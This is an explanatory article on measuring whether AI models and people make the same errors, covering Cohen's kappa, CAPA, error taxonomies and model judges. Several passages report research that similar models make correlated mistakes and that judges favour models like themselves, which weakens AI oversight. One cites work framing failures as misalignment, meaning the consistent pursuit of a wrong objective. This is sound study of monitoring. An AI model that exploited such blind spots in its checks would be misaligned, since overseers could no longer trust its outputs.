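A model can match people's error rate in every condition and still fail on different items. Researchers check for this by comparing answers item by item. *Error consistency* is the degree to which two systems fail on the same items beyond what would be expected from their accuracies alone.

Suppose two systems take the same test of 100 items. Each fails 20, and they share 10 of those failures:

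| | Second system right | Second system wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First system right | 70 | 10 |
| First system wrong | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 items, counting both the items they both get right and those they both get wrong, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Most of this would occur even if their errors had nothing to do with each other. Both would then be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, an expected agreement of 0.68. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the two systems fill:

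κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Kappa would be 1 if the systems failed the same 20 items, 0 if they shared four failures, the number expected by chance, and −0.25 if they shared none. Jacob Cohen introduced the statistic in 1960 to measure agreement between people who sort the same material into categories, and researchers still use it for that purpose.

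*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa, for two equally accurate systems, as the share of items on which the second in effect copies the first's result. Here, a kappa of 0.375 means that the second system copies on 37.5% of items. On the rest, it has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the first. When the first system fails, the second therefore fails with probability 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5, which gives the 10 shared failures.

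This matters to anyone who uses one system to check another. If a disagreement triggers a review, a second system whose failures were unrelated to the first's would let through about four of the first system's 20 failures, while this one could let through 10.

### Image classifiers and people

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used kappa to compare people with convolutional neural networks, then the standard kind of image classifier. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. On ordinary photographs, people and networks both scored about 96%, which leaves few errors to compare. The main experiments therefore used silhouettes, line drawings, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. These are some of the results for the mixed pictures:

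| Pair | κ |
| --- | --- |
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet (a network from 2012) and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 (a standard network) and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S (a network inspired by the primate brain) and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S was at the time a leading model of how primates see, but its errors were almost the same as those of an ordinary network and hardly related to those of people. The networks also agreed with each other more than people did. The highest agreement in the study, 0.793, was between two networks with quite different designs. Taking a vote among several such networks would therefore help less than one might hope.

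Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, tended to make more humanlike errors on silhouettes (measured by human-network kappa), but not on line drawings or the mixed pictures.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people and these networks probably use very different strategies. They treat shared errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. For instance, two sorting programs can produce identical lists by different steps.

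Kappa can also be well above zero just because some items are harder than others, as a blurred photograph may be for any system. Suppose two systems always get the same half of the items right and each has an independent 60% chance of getting each remaining item right. Both score 80%, and they agree on all the easy items and on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the hard ones. Observed agreement is 0.76, which gives a kappa of 0.25, although the systems have nothing in common except that the same items are hard for both.

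A low kappa can have other causes, such as a difference in accuracy. On average, people got 75% of the silhouettes right and the networks got 54%. At those accuracies, even a network that failed every silhouette a person failed would also fail others, so kappa could not exceed about 0.56.

Networks have since become much more accurate. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested newer ones on six artificial distortions, such as covering a picture with small pieces of other pictures. They wanted distortions that were absent from the models' training data, because image collections from the web already contain plenty of blur and noise. Nineteen people classified 11,400 pictures in a laboratory, with an average accuracy of 47.0%. The best person scored 55.2%, and the best model scored 67.5%.

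The paper reports that kappa between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 in one passage, and from 0 to 0.4 in another. Li and colleagues conclude that the models have overtaken people without becoming more like them. Results on the pictures covered with small patches suggest how this could happen, because some models still did better than people when the patches hid about 92% of the object, the highest setting, probably by using what remained of the background.

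But the upper end of that range, 0.45, might be about as high as the kappa between two people. The experiment can't test this, because each person saw different pictures. In the 2020 study, two people reached only 0.331 on the mixed pictures, though the two sets of pictures are too different for a direct comparison. Accuracy also limits kappa here, to about 0.6 for a model that scores 67.5% and people who average 47.0%.

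### How many trials kappa needs

Kappa is noisy because it depends on a small number of shared failures. In the example with 100 items, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.15 to 0.60, so the true overlap could be anywhere from slight to considerable.

Klein and colleagues calculate such intervals by bootstrapping. They draw N items at random from a test of N items, allowing repeats, and recalculate kappa. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the values as the interval. In their simulations, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, roughly the size of the difference that earlier work found between people and machines. Halving the width takes about four times as many trials.

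They recommend at least 1,000 trials for each person or model, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. That many trials is easy to run on a computer but demanding for people. Li and colleagues collected 600 trials per person, and at their pace of up to 4.5 seconds per picture, 1,000 would take about 75 minutes without breaks. The line-drawing experiment in "Beyond accuracy" had 160 trials per person.

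The limit on accuracy is needed because kappa becomes uninformative as accuracy approaches 100%. If both systems get everything right, the formula divides zero by zero. If only one does, kappa is 0 regardless of which errors the other makes. Tests that a strong model nearly always passes therefore provide very little evidence about whether its errors resemble those of people or other systems.

Klein and colleagues then recalculated two well-known rankings of vision models. The first came from a 2021 comparison of 52 models with people. Its main result still held: people were more consistent with each other than any model was with them. The order of the models was less certain, because every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the original order and the recalculated ones averaged 0.88, meaning that about 94% of pairs of models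 kept their order. The ranking can therefore distinguish the top models from the bottom ones, but not models in adjacent places.

The second was Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain and uses error consistency as one of its measures. One model was clearly the most consistent with people, but any of the others in the top ten could have ranked second. These intervals are estimates, because Brain-Score had not stored the models' individual answers, so Klein and colleagues had to simulate them.

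### The same item but a different mistake

Error consistency uses only whether each answer is right or wrong. Two models that miss the same 50 of 100 multiple-choice questions have a kappa of 1 even if they never choose the same wrong option. This omission is serious for a study of failure modes, because the wrong option a model chooses is often the best clue to why it failed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a replacement called CAPA. It has the same form as kappa but counts agreement on the answer itself. If both models name a single option for each question, observed agreement is the share of questions on which they name the same one. Expected agreement is

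a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the models' accuracies and k is the number of options. The division by k − 1 is there because two unrelated models that are both wrong would choose the same wrong option only some of the time.

With four options, expected agreement in the example with 10 shared failures falls from 0.68 to 0.653. If the systems chose the same wrong option all ten times, observed agreement is still 0.80 and CAPA is 0.42. If they chose different wrong options every time, observed agreement is 0.70 and CAPA is 0.13. Ordinary kappa is 0.375 in both cases.

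The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that split their probability almost evenly between the same two answers no longer count as opposites when their top answers differ. However, a model compared with itself scores 1 only if it puts all its probability on one option for every item, so CAPA can rise when models become more confident, even if they don't become more alike. Goel and colleagues report that other similarity measures showed the same trends as CAPA, though less clearly.

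In one test using CAPA to measure similarity between models, nine language models marked free-text answers from 39 models to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, without seeing the correct answers. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the marks it received (average r = 0.84). This is partly because accurate models resemble good judges, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

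Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of recruiters to prefer candidates like themselves. Shared errors would explain it more simply, without any preference for similar models, because a judge that would give the same wrong answer as the model it is marking will accept that answer. In either case, using a different model as the judge does not make the judgment independent.

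The most worrying result is that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this by dividing 130 models into five groups by accuracy and comparing each model with others in its group from different developers. Good models fail mainly on hard questions, but this seems to explain little of the trend, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The models are from 2024 and earlier, and it is unclear whether the trend has continued. If it has, a second model is becoming less useful as a check as people find it harder to spot the errors themselves.

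Training can also benefit when models make different errors. When Goel and colleagues trained larger models on the answers of smaller ones, the larger models improved most on tasks where the two models' errors had differed most (r = −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the gap in accuracy).

All these similarities come from multiple-choice questions. Even in the experiment with free-text answers, the researchers computed similarity from a multiple-choice version of the same questions, and they leave a measure for free text to future work. It is hard to decide when two free-text answers contain the same error, since two programs can delete the same files with different code. Researchers can still calculate ordinary kappa from right and wrong marks alone, but a finer measure needs a rule for what counts as the same error, and the result will depend on how broad that rule is.

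### Everyday reasoning and invented words

Two studies from 2026 compared language models with people item by item and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Neither used kappa.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios with two possible completions. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The expected answer is "colder". People and models both tended to get this wrong, but both did very well when the soup was on the stove.

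People averaged 71% accuracy, and gemma-4-12b, the model that resembled them most, averaged 61%. Across the 22 combinations of topic and question format, its results correlated with people's accuracy at r = 0.89. Within each combination, the match on individual questions was only moderate, but it was present across the models in general and remained after Studdiford and Lupyan allowed for how common the words were. The most accurate models, including DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%), were less humanlike because they avoided mistakes that people make.

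Small changes of content had large effects. With coffee on the table instead of soup, 79% of people answered "colder", but with stew, fewer than 1% did. Because nearly everyone contradicted the answer key on the stew version, and many may have assumed that Ali was heating the stew, it is doubtful that all these answers are errors of reasoning. This doubt does not weaken the comparison between people and models, because there are only two options, so a person and a model that are both marked wrong gave the same answer.

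Studdiford and Lupyan also investigated why the models resembled people by switching off small components called attention heads. Switching off heads that responded to the particular objects in a scenario reduced the resemblance much more than switching off heads that responded to its abstract structure. They conclude that the humanlike pattern comes from matching familiar content. This experiment cannot be done on people, so the same conclusion about them is inferred from their similar behaviour.

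*Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) uses invented words. In the first of its two Italian experiments, the test-taker sees a real word, such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism), and chooses which of two invented words, such as *enfi* and *mavinchi*, is closer to it in meaning. In the second, the test-taker sees an invented word and chooses between two real ones. Neither experiment has right answers, so they measure agreement with people rather than shared error.

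Guessing would match 50% of people's choices. With two invented words to choose from, five models matched between 48.5% and 58.8%, and only one of the ten combinations of model and prompt was reliably above chance. With two real words, four of the five models beat chance with at least one prompt, and the best result was 59.7%. The models did better than these figures suggest, because people disagreed with each other. Given the average split in their answers, even a model that always gave the most popular answer would match at most about 71% of individual choices.

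A much simpler program, fastText, matched 66.3% of choices in the first experiment and 58.1% in the second. It represents a word by the overlapping strings of letters in it. Language models receive words already cut into tokens, which can hide the parts that carry meaning for an Italian reader. GPT-4o's tokens for *mesetta* include the real suffix *-etta*, but *silargloipe* becomes *sil*, *arg*, *lo* and *ipe*. Chen and colleagues suggest this as one explanation and mostly English training data as another. The comparison favours fastText because the original researchers used its scores to choose the items.

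The tasks explain much of the difference between the two studies. A model's training data includes many mentions of soup and stoves, written by the same kind of people who took the test. It probably doesn't include *mavinchi*, and the model lacks access to some of what people use to interpret such a word. Results were better when there were real words to choose from, which fits this explanation.

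The studies also use different measures, so a correlation of 0.89 cannot be compared directly with an agreement of 59.7%. Studdiford and Lupyan correlated averages over many people and questions, which removes most of the noise in individual answers, and their highest figure is for the best-fitting of 46 models. Chen and colleagues compared each model with individual people's single choices, where the noise remains. A fair comparison of the tasks would require giving both to the same models and scoring them in the same way.

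### Repeated runs of one model

If a model's answers change between runs, they can't consistently match those of another model or a person. Chen and colleagues ran every experiment three times, and the models gave the same answer all three times for only 16% to 60% of the items. A model guessing at random between two options would do so for 25%. People's answers also vary. When Studdiford and Lupyan asked 70 new participants some of the same questions twice, accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.60.

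Kappa can measure this too, if one treats two runs of the same model as two systems. Let qᵢ be the probability that the model gets item i right in any one run, and m its average accuracy. If the runs are independent, their expected kappa is

κ = variance of qᵢ across items / (m(1 − m))

Two runs of the same system have a kappa of 0 if the system has an 80% chance of answering each item correctly, and a kappa of 1 if it always fails the same 20 items. A shared strategy therefore requires shared errors only if those errors are repeatable. A low kappa between a model and a person is hard to interpret without knowing how consistent each is with itself.

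To separate repeatable from variable error in the answers themselves, one can split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around their own average. For a multiple-choice question, one can write each answer as a row of zeros with a 1 for the chosen option, and add up squared differences. If A is correct and the model chooses A in 70% of runs and B, C and D in 10% each, then

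bias² = (1 − 0.7)² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12

variance = 0.7 × 0.3 + 3 × (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.48

Variance makes up 0.48/0.60, or 80%, of this model's error. Other patterns give very different shares:

| Answers over many runs (A is correct) | Bias² | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A 70%; B, C and D 10% each | 0.12 | 0.48 | 80% |
| A 30%; B 70% | 0.98 | 0.42 | 30% |
| B 100% | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |

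A majority vote over many runs would correct the first model's errors but make the second model wrong almost every time. GPT-5.2's answers to the question about the drone and the boat belong in the last row because they were wrong in the same way in all 30 attempts.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) calls the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence" and applies it to AI safety. Failures dominated by bias would look like misalignment, the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, while those dominated by variance would look more like industrial accidents. The title refers to Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 suggestion that as entities become more intelligent, a single goal describes their behaviour less well. In a synthetic environment, variance came to dominate the error as models grew larger.

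Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as the model becomes more stable. If bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.05 while variance falls from 0.30 to 0.15, variance's share rises from 50% to 75%, but the model has become more accurate and more stable. The share also depends on how the researcher runs the model. Setting the model to always give its most probable answer removes nearly all the variance, and turns an error that occurred in 60% of runs into one that occurs every time.

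High variance doesn't rule out a failure mode either. Suppose a model gets each negated question wrong in a random half of its runs and always gets every other question right. Much of its error on the negated questions is variance, and nobody can predict which runs will fail, but one can still predict exactly which questions are at risk.

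## Sorting free-form outputs into kinds of error

Most of the tests described so far begin with a suspected error and check whether it occurs. For example, Jones and Steinhardt guessed that Codex would copy lines of code, then counted the copied lines. Researchers can also start by collecting wrong answers, then read them and draw categories from what they find. This produces an *error taxonomy*, a set of named error categories with rules for assigning outputs to them.

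Sorting free-form outputs can reveal errors that nobody thought to test for, including ones that people never make. But it lacks the controls of an experiment. A signature rate compares altered prompts with unaltered ones, whereas a taxonomy usually describes only the failures. If 7% of a model's wrong answers contain irrelevant material, we need to know how often its right answers do too before we can tell whether the material is related to the errors.

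### From notes to categories

Building a taxonomy by hand usually takes six steps:

1. Read a sample of failures and write a short note, called a code, on what went wrong in each.
2. Group similar codes into draft categories.
3. Define each category, with examples and a rule for borderline cases.
4. Have two people label the same outputs without consulting each other.
5. Measure their agreement beyond chance, usually with Cohen's kappa.
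6. Discuss the disagreements, rewrite the rules and repeat steps 4 and 5 on new outputs.

The last step must use new outputs because two people who have just argued over a set of answers will agree about them. Once agreement is high enough, one person can label the rest.

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) summarises MAST, a well-known taxonomy of failures in teams of agents. Cemri and colleagues analysed 150 logs with expert annotators, whose agreement reached a kappa of 0.88. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result.

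### One wrong answer, two categories

The hardest rules to write are for answers that fit more than one category. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, print one such answer. The problem was to find all positive whole numbers that satisfy

a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001

The solutions are the three orderings of 10, 10 and 1. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite found all three but gave only (1, 10, 10) as its final answer. It also didn't finish its search. It worked down from 12 as the largest number but stopped partway through the cases for 10 and never tried 9.

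The taxonomy has one category for leaving out required content and another for incomplete reasoning, and this answer fits both. If raters label the first error, the answer counts as incomplete reasoning, because the model stopped searching before it wrote its final answer. If they label the first error that made the answer wrong, it counts as missing content, because the untried cases contain no solutions, so skipping them did no harm. The two rules sound almost identical, so raters need to know exactly which one applies.

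Another option is to allow several labels for each failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) does this because failures in teams of agents can have several interacting causes. The percentages then don't add up to 100, and a category's total doesn't show how many failures would disappear if a developer fixed only that problem.

### A taxonomy built by a model

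ErrorMap, the method that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues developed, hands the reading and sorting to a language model, gpt-oss-120b:

1. The judge model receives a question, a wrong answer, any reference answer, and up to three correct answers from other models.
2. It lists what a correct answer requires and checks the wrong answer against each requirement, quoting the relevant passages.
3. It picks the first major error that caused the failure and gives it a short label, such as "Incomplete solution set".
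4. It groups the labels into categories, one batch at a time, and revises the categories with each new batch.
5. It assigns each label to a single category. Repeating steps 4 and 5 within a category produces subcategories.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied this to 83 models and 35 datasets, which covered mathematics, medicine, programming, tables and the use of software tools. They sampled about 10% of each model's failures, roughly 7,000 in all. The resulting taxonomy, ErrorAtlas, has 17 main categories. These are the six most common:

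| Category | Share of failures |
| --- | --- |
| Missing required element | 15.6% |
| Misinterpreted specification | 11.5% |
| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% |
| Computation error | 8.5% |
| Output formatting error | 7.7% |

They point out that researchers have paid little attention to missing content, although it is the most common category. But some of these failures may reflect demanding reference answers. For instance, when asked "what does tasmar contain", GPT-4o named the drug's active ingredient and explained what it treats. The judge marked the answer as a failure because it did not list the inactive ingredients, such as talc and titanium dioxide. Many people asking that question would have been satisfied with GPT-4o's answer.

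A model's failure profile is the distribution of its errors across the categories. Among the models compared on the HELM Capabilities benchmark, Claude 3.5 Haiku was the most prone to logical errors and Mixtral 8x22B was the most prone to computation errors. Gemini 1.5 Pro made far fewer computation errors than the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash, so Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that Pro may be worth the extra cost for work that involves calculation but not for ordinary writing.

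Error profiles can be misleading when they show only percentages. If a new version of a model makes 20 logical errors instead of 50 and still makes 10 formatting errors, formatting errors rise from 17% to 33% of the total, although formatting is no worse. Comparing error counts on the same questions avoids this problem.

The main accuracy checks also relied on a model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. It accepted 91.1% of the judge's explanations of individual errors. When given the category the judge had assigned and another picked at random, it chose the assigned one 92% of the time. The second test is easy because a random alternative is usually far-fetched. For example, incomplete reasoning is much easier to distinguish from a unit conversion error than from missing content.

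Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also tested how much the results depended on the set-up. Rebuilding the taxonomy with a reworded prompt and a larger sample recovered 88% of the original categories, while rebuilding it with a smaller model and half the original sample recovered 52%. They then reworded the prompt that explains individual errors and compared 100 of the new labels with the originals by hand. Of these, 25% named a different error, and most of the others described the same error in more general or more specific terms. The list of categories therefore seems more stable than the labels given to individual errors.

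On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, ErrorMap's profile of GPT-4o resembled the one the test's creators produced by hand. This is encouraging, but two raters can reach similar totals while putting different answers in each category.

### Errors in the order of the work

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, arranged their categories in the order in which a scientist analyses data. They tested 15 models on questions about datasets from five sciences, read the wrong answers and found five recurring errors. The examples below are for an invented question, whether fertiliser raises crop yields in dry years:

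| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | The model misreads the question | It analyses every year |
| Variable | It uses the wrong data | It analyses plant height instead of yield |
| Function | It chooses or applies the wrong method | It compares total yields from fields of different sizes |
| Relationship | It misjudges how the variables are related | It treats a chance pattern as a real link |
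| Conclusion | Its conclusion does not follow from the analysis | It finds no clear difference but recommends fertiliser |

Shi and colleagues labeled each wrong answer by the first error in this sequence. They then divided the number of errors of each type by the number of examples in which that type could occur. Function errors were most common in prediction tasks (37.7%), and relationship errors were most common in tasks about the mechanism behind a result (32.1%). Two Llama models often had rates of variable errors above 30%. GPT-5.4 made mostly function errors, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer of those and more relationship errors.

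Shi and colleagues conclude that stronger models make fewer scope and variable errors but continue to make errors later in the analysis. The labelling rule alone could produce part of this pattern. Suppose a weak model uses the wrong data in 40 of 100 questions and chooses the wrong method in 30% of the remaining 60. It gets 40 variable errors and 18 function errors. A better model that uses the wrong data in only 10 questions, but is no better at choosing methods, gets 10 variable errors and 27 function errors (30% of 90). It gets 50% more function errors than the weak model because it reaches that stage more often.

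Dividing by the number of answers that reached the stage would give 30% for both models. Shi and colleagues' definition does not specify whether their denominator excludes answers that had already gone wrong. They acknowledge that labelling only the first error may undercount later ones. The article gives no figure for agreement between raters, so it is unclear whether other people would assign the same labels.

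### Errors that return on a second attempt

Categories also let researchers check whether a model repeats the same kind of mistake when it tries again. *Illusions of reflection* describes an experiment in which eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to write trick questions like the one about the bat and the ball. In half of the 64 sessions they had to invent four questions, and in the other half they had to find four existing ones that were not part of a published reflection test.

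Three judge models checked each question, and it failed if any of them objected. The failure categories came from the task's rules. The most common included copying a published test question, changing one only superficially, and requiring too much arithmetic or algebra. After a failure, the model that wrote the question explained what had gone wrong and wrote itself advice in three forms: keywords, an explanation, and step-by-step instructions. It then tried again with each form of advice, and once with none.

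| Task | Valid at first | Valid after a retry | Success rate of retries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inventing questions | 17.2% | 28.1% | 13% |
| Finding questions | 28.9% | 60.2% | 44% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two, because only failed questions were retried. For the first row, it is (28.1 − 17.2)/(100 − 17.2), or 13%.

The researchers attribute the improvement mainly to having another chance, not to the models finding and correcting their mistakes. This fits the invented questions, where a retry was slightly less likely to succeed than a first attempt. It fits the other task less well, because retries there succeeded much more often than first attempts. Even so, retrying without advice worked about as well as retrying with keywords or instructions, so much of the gain may not have come from the advice.

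Of 567 failed retries, 85.4% fell into the same category as the original failure. Many would have matched by chance, because most failures were of a few kinds. For example, if 85% of all failures were in one category and 15% in another, two unrelated failures would match 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time. The researchers estimated the actual chance level by shuffling the categories of the failed retries within each combination of task and type of advice. This gave 74.7%, so the evidence for repetition is the 10.7-point excess over chance.

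In one session, o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads that double every day, reasoning that it was not part of the reflection test, though it is one of the test's best-known questions. On the second attempt, o4-mini submitted the same riddle with the same justification.

Two graduate students labelled a fifth of the questions. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.55 with each other and 0.54 with the judge models. The judges therefore did about as well as a second person would have, although neither figure is high. Most of the disagreements were about borderline cases, such as whether a question was new or a variation on an old one. Because the same judges labelled both attempts, a consistent mistake could have made some failures look like repeats.

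### When people agree with each other but not with the model

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, reports much lower agreement between people and a model judge. Twelve models solved school mathematics problems in eleven languages, which produced 2,316 usable answers. Claude Sonnet 5 acted as the inspector and looked for evidence of three kinds of error:

- Compositional Collapse: the answer mentions a required part of the problem, then drops or misuses it.
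- Reasoning Drift: the early steps are correct, but a later step introduces an error that affects the rest.
- Format Instability: the answer breaks a required format.

Wrong answers with no evidence for any of the first three categories went into a fourth. Collapse appeared to be the most common error in every model. But 50.1% of the failures contained evidence for more than one category, nearly always Collapse and Drift, and the program that assigned the final label checked for Collapse first and stopped at the first match. When Beesetty had it check for Drift first, Drift became the most common error in 11 of the 12 models. Across the six possible orders, the share of failures labelled Collapse ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%.

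The definitions make this overlap almost inevitable. Suppose a tank fills at 5 litres a minute for ten minutes and then at 3 litres a minute. A model writes that the rate changes but uses 5 litres a minute throughout. This is Collapse, because the model mentioned a required detail and then dropped it, and it is also Drift, because a later step spoiled a correct beginning. A rule to label only the first error would not help, because this single error meets both definitions.

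Beesetty then asked native speakers of the eleven languages to judge 179 answers. They agreed with the inspector almost perfectly on which answers were correct (κ = 0.932). On the 142 answers they considered wrong, they also judged whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it:

| | Inspector: Collapse | Inspector: not Collapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person: Collapse | 38 | 14 |
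| Person: not Collapse | 56 | 34 |

They agreed on 72 of the 142 answers (50.7%). Given how often each used the label, they would be expected to agree on 45.7% by chance, so kappa is (0.507 − 0.457)/(1 − 0.457), or about 0.09.

A result this low could mean that the category is too vague for anyone to apply, or that the inspector was applying it differently from people. To find out, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the same 142 answers. Claude Sonnet 5 also labelled them again, this time with the instructions that the people had received. Leaving out answers that a rater marked "Unclear", the results were:

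| Pair of raters | Answers | κ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First and second person | 121 | 0.659 |
| First person and original inspector | 121 | 0.074 |
| Second person and original inspector | 121 | 0.094 |
| First person and inspector with people's instructions | 106 | 0.537 |
| Second person and inspector with people's instructions | 106 | 0.636 |
| Inspector with original and with people's instructions | 106 | 0.197 |

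People could apply the category fairly consistently, and so could the model once it had the same instructions. The original prompt differed from those instructions in four ways: it also counted invented details, asked for evidence of every kind of error in every answer, gave no example, and told the inspector to judge against the reference answer. The experiment changed all four together, so it cannot show which mattered.

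Beesetty attributes most of the gap to the prompt rather than the model. The new instructions clearly had a large effect, but the choice of model mattered too. Qwen2.5-32b, which also used the original prompt, found Collapse in only 13.2% of the failures, compared with about 41% for people and much higher rates for the original inspector. The improved inspector also skipped 15 of the 121 answers as unclear, and these may have been the hardest. The two people had seen the same example, which may have led them to the same narrow reading of the category.

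Some of the disagreement came from faulty questions. In one problem, the task is to find what percentage of some puppies have spots. In the English version, Ibrahim's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations don't mention the spots. The reference answer is 801/900, or 89%, while the translated text supports 99/900, or 11%. No model matched the reference answer in either language, on this problem or on its twin, which has the same fault. The inspector found Collapse in 27 of the sample's 32 Bengali and Chinese answers, while the two groups of people found it in 4 and 8. Most of these models had correctly solved the problem as translated.

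Over the whole sample, the inspector used the label Collapse 1.81 times as often as the first group of people did. Excluding this pair of problems in every language lowered the ratio to 1.17, but agreement on individual answers remained low, with a kappa of 0.180.

Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares models by their kinds of error:

- Change the order in which the program tests the categories.
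- Report how many failures fit more than one category.
- Have people label a sample that includes the difficult cases.
- If the judge uses a label more often than people do, read the answers responsible for the difference.

An early sample shows why difficult cases matter. It covered only six languages, and the models did well in most of them. In this sample, the inspector and people used the label almost equally often (62.1% and 58.6%).

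The study shows that a judge can be excellent at marking answers right or wrong and still be poor at explaining them. It covers one taxonomy and eight basic mathematics problems with different numbers, so it does not prove that other taxonomies are unreliable. ErrorAtlas has no fixed order of tests to reverse, but its judge must still choose one error and one category for each failure. A second model's approval of those choices is weaker evidence than agreement among people who labelled the answers independently.

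### When automated labels are good enough

The main argument for automated coding is the amount of reading involved. Building ErrorAtlas took about three hours. A person who spent five minutes on each of the 7,000 failures would need nearly 600 hours, and would have to start again for every new set of models.

Human labels are also imperfect, so a model's agreement with people should be compared with people's agreement with each other. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a model and two people labelled logs of agents solving reasoning problems, using 17 error codes. The model agreed with people on 88.0% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.538, which was comparable to the agreement between the two people. The kappa is much lower than the percentage because it corrects for chance agreement. Most codes do not apply to most logs, so raters would agree about 74% of the time by chance.

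Reliability can vary greatly between categories of the same taxonomy. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) studied models that developers had compressed to run on cheaper hardware. Two people applied its categories with a kappa of 0.906, and a Llama model then labelled 30,000 outputs. On a separate sample of 600, two model judges agreed 71.3% of the time:

| Category | Agreement between model judges |
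| --- | --- |
| No failure | 90.3% |
| Shortcut Collapse | 80.6% |
| Premise Hijacking | 38.8% |
| Overcounting (needless work after reaching the right answer) | 7.7% |
| Confidence Snowballing (an early error carried through unnoticed) | 0% |

High agreement between people did not guarantee that models could apply the subtler categories, so the researchers treat their results for the last two categories as less certain. *MAESTRO* (2026), a study of teams of agents, likewise found that judge models disagreed about the detailed causes of failures even when given the same definitions and inputs.

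A reasonable procedure is to have two people and the model label the same sample using the same instructions, then measure agreement separately for each category. The model can then label the remaining outputs in the categories where it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. Rare categories need extra examples in the sample, because a kappa based on three or four cases is almost meaningless.

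### Error analysis as a check on the test

The errors also provide evidence about the benchmark itself. If a test is meant to measure reasoning, most failures on it should be failures of reasoning. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and drew up a checklist for improving their construct validity. The part on error analysis asks a benchmark's creators to do three things:

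- Describe the common kinds of failure and count them.
- Investigate whether the failures are related to something the test was not meant to measure.
- If they are, report any bias this causes in the scores.

Bean and colleagues apply the checklist to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. GSM8K's creators published no error analysis, but other researchers later sorted the errors into types and used the results to improve models.

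*MASLab* (2025) shows how much sorting errors by kind can change the meaning of a score. It tested AgentVerse, a system in which several copies of a model work together, on a set of mathematics problems. When the system used a small Qwen model, 57% of its failures occurred because it did not produce text in the format it required and so never gave a final answer. The score would therefore be a poor measure of the model's mathematical ability, though still a fair measure of the whole system's usefulness.

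Deciding which errors count as irrelevant can be difficult. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues estimate that about 44% of the errors on three demanding benchmarks had little to do with reasoning. Half of these were computation errors. But one of the benchmarks, Omni-MATH, is a set of mathematics problems, and many people would consider calculation part of what it tests. The 44% estimate therefore depends on a narrow definition of reasoning. Ambiguity like this is why Bean and colleagues ask benchmark creators to define what they are measuring before they write the test.

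Model judges may also blame the question too rarely. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) studied models that process pictures and text. Three of its authors and two model judges sorted 127 apparent errors into genuine mistakes, faulty or ambiguous questions, and format problems. The majority of the human raters blamed the question in 15.7% of cases, compared with 10.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.6% for GPT-5.4. The puppies without spots led to the same kind of disagreement. Benchmark creators who leave this check entirely to a model may therefore miss some faulty questions.

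## Predicting errors from how the model was trained

Experiments adapted from psychology test for mistakes that people make, so they can miss mistakes that only a machine would make. Jones and Steinhardt suggested that analogies with evolution or other complex systems might reveal other errors, and they also called for methods that need no analogy.

*Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) proposes predicting a model's errors from how it was trained. The paper points out that many tasks have one right answer and many wrong ones. A model that is usually right will therefore agree with people most of the time, and a test written to catch human mistakes may miss the mistakes that people don't make.

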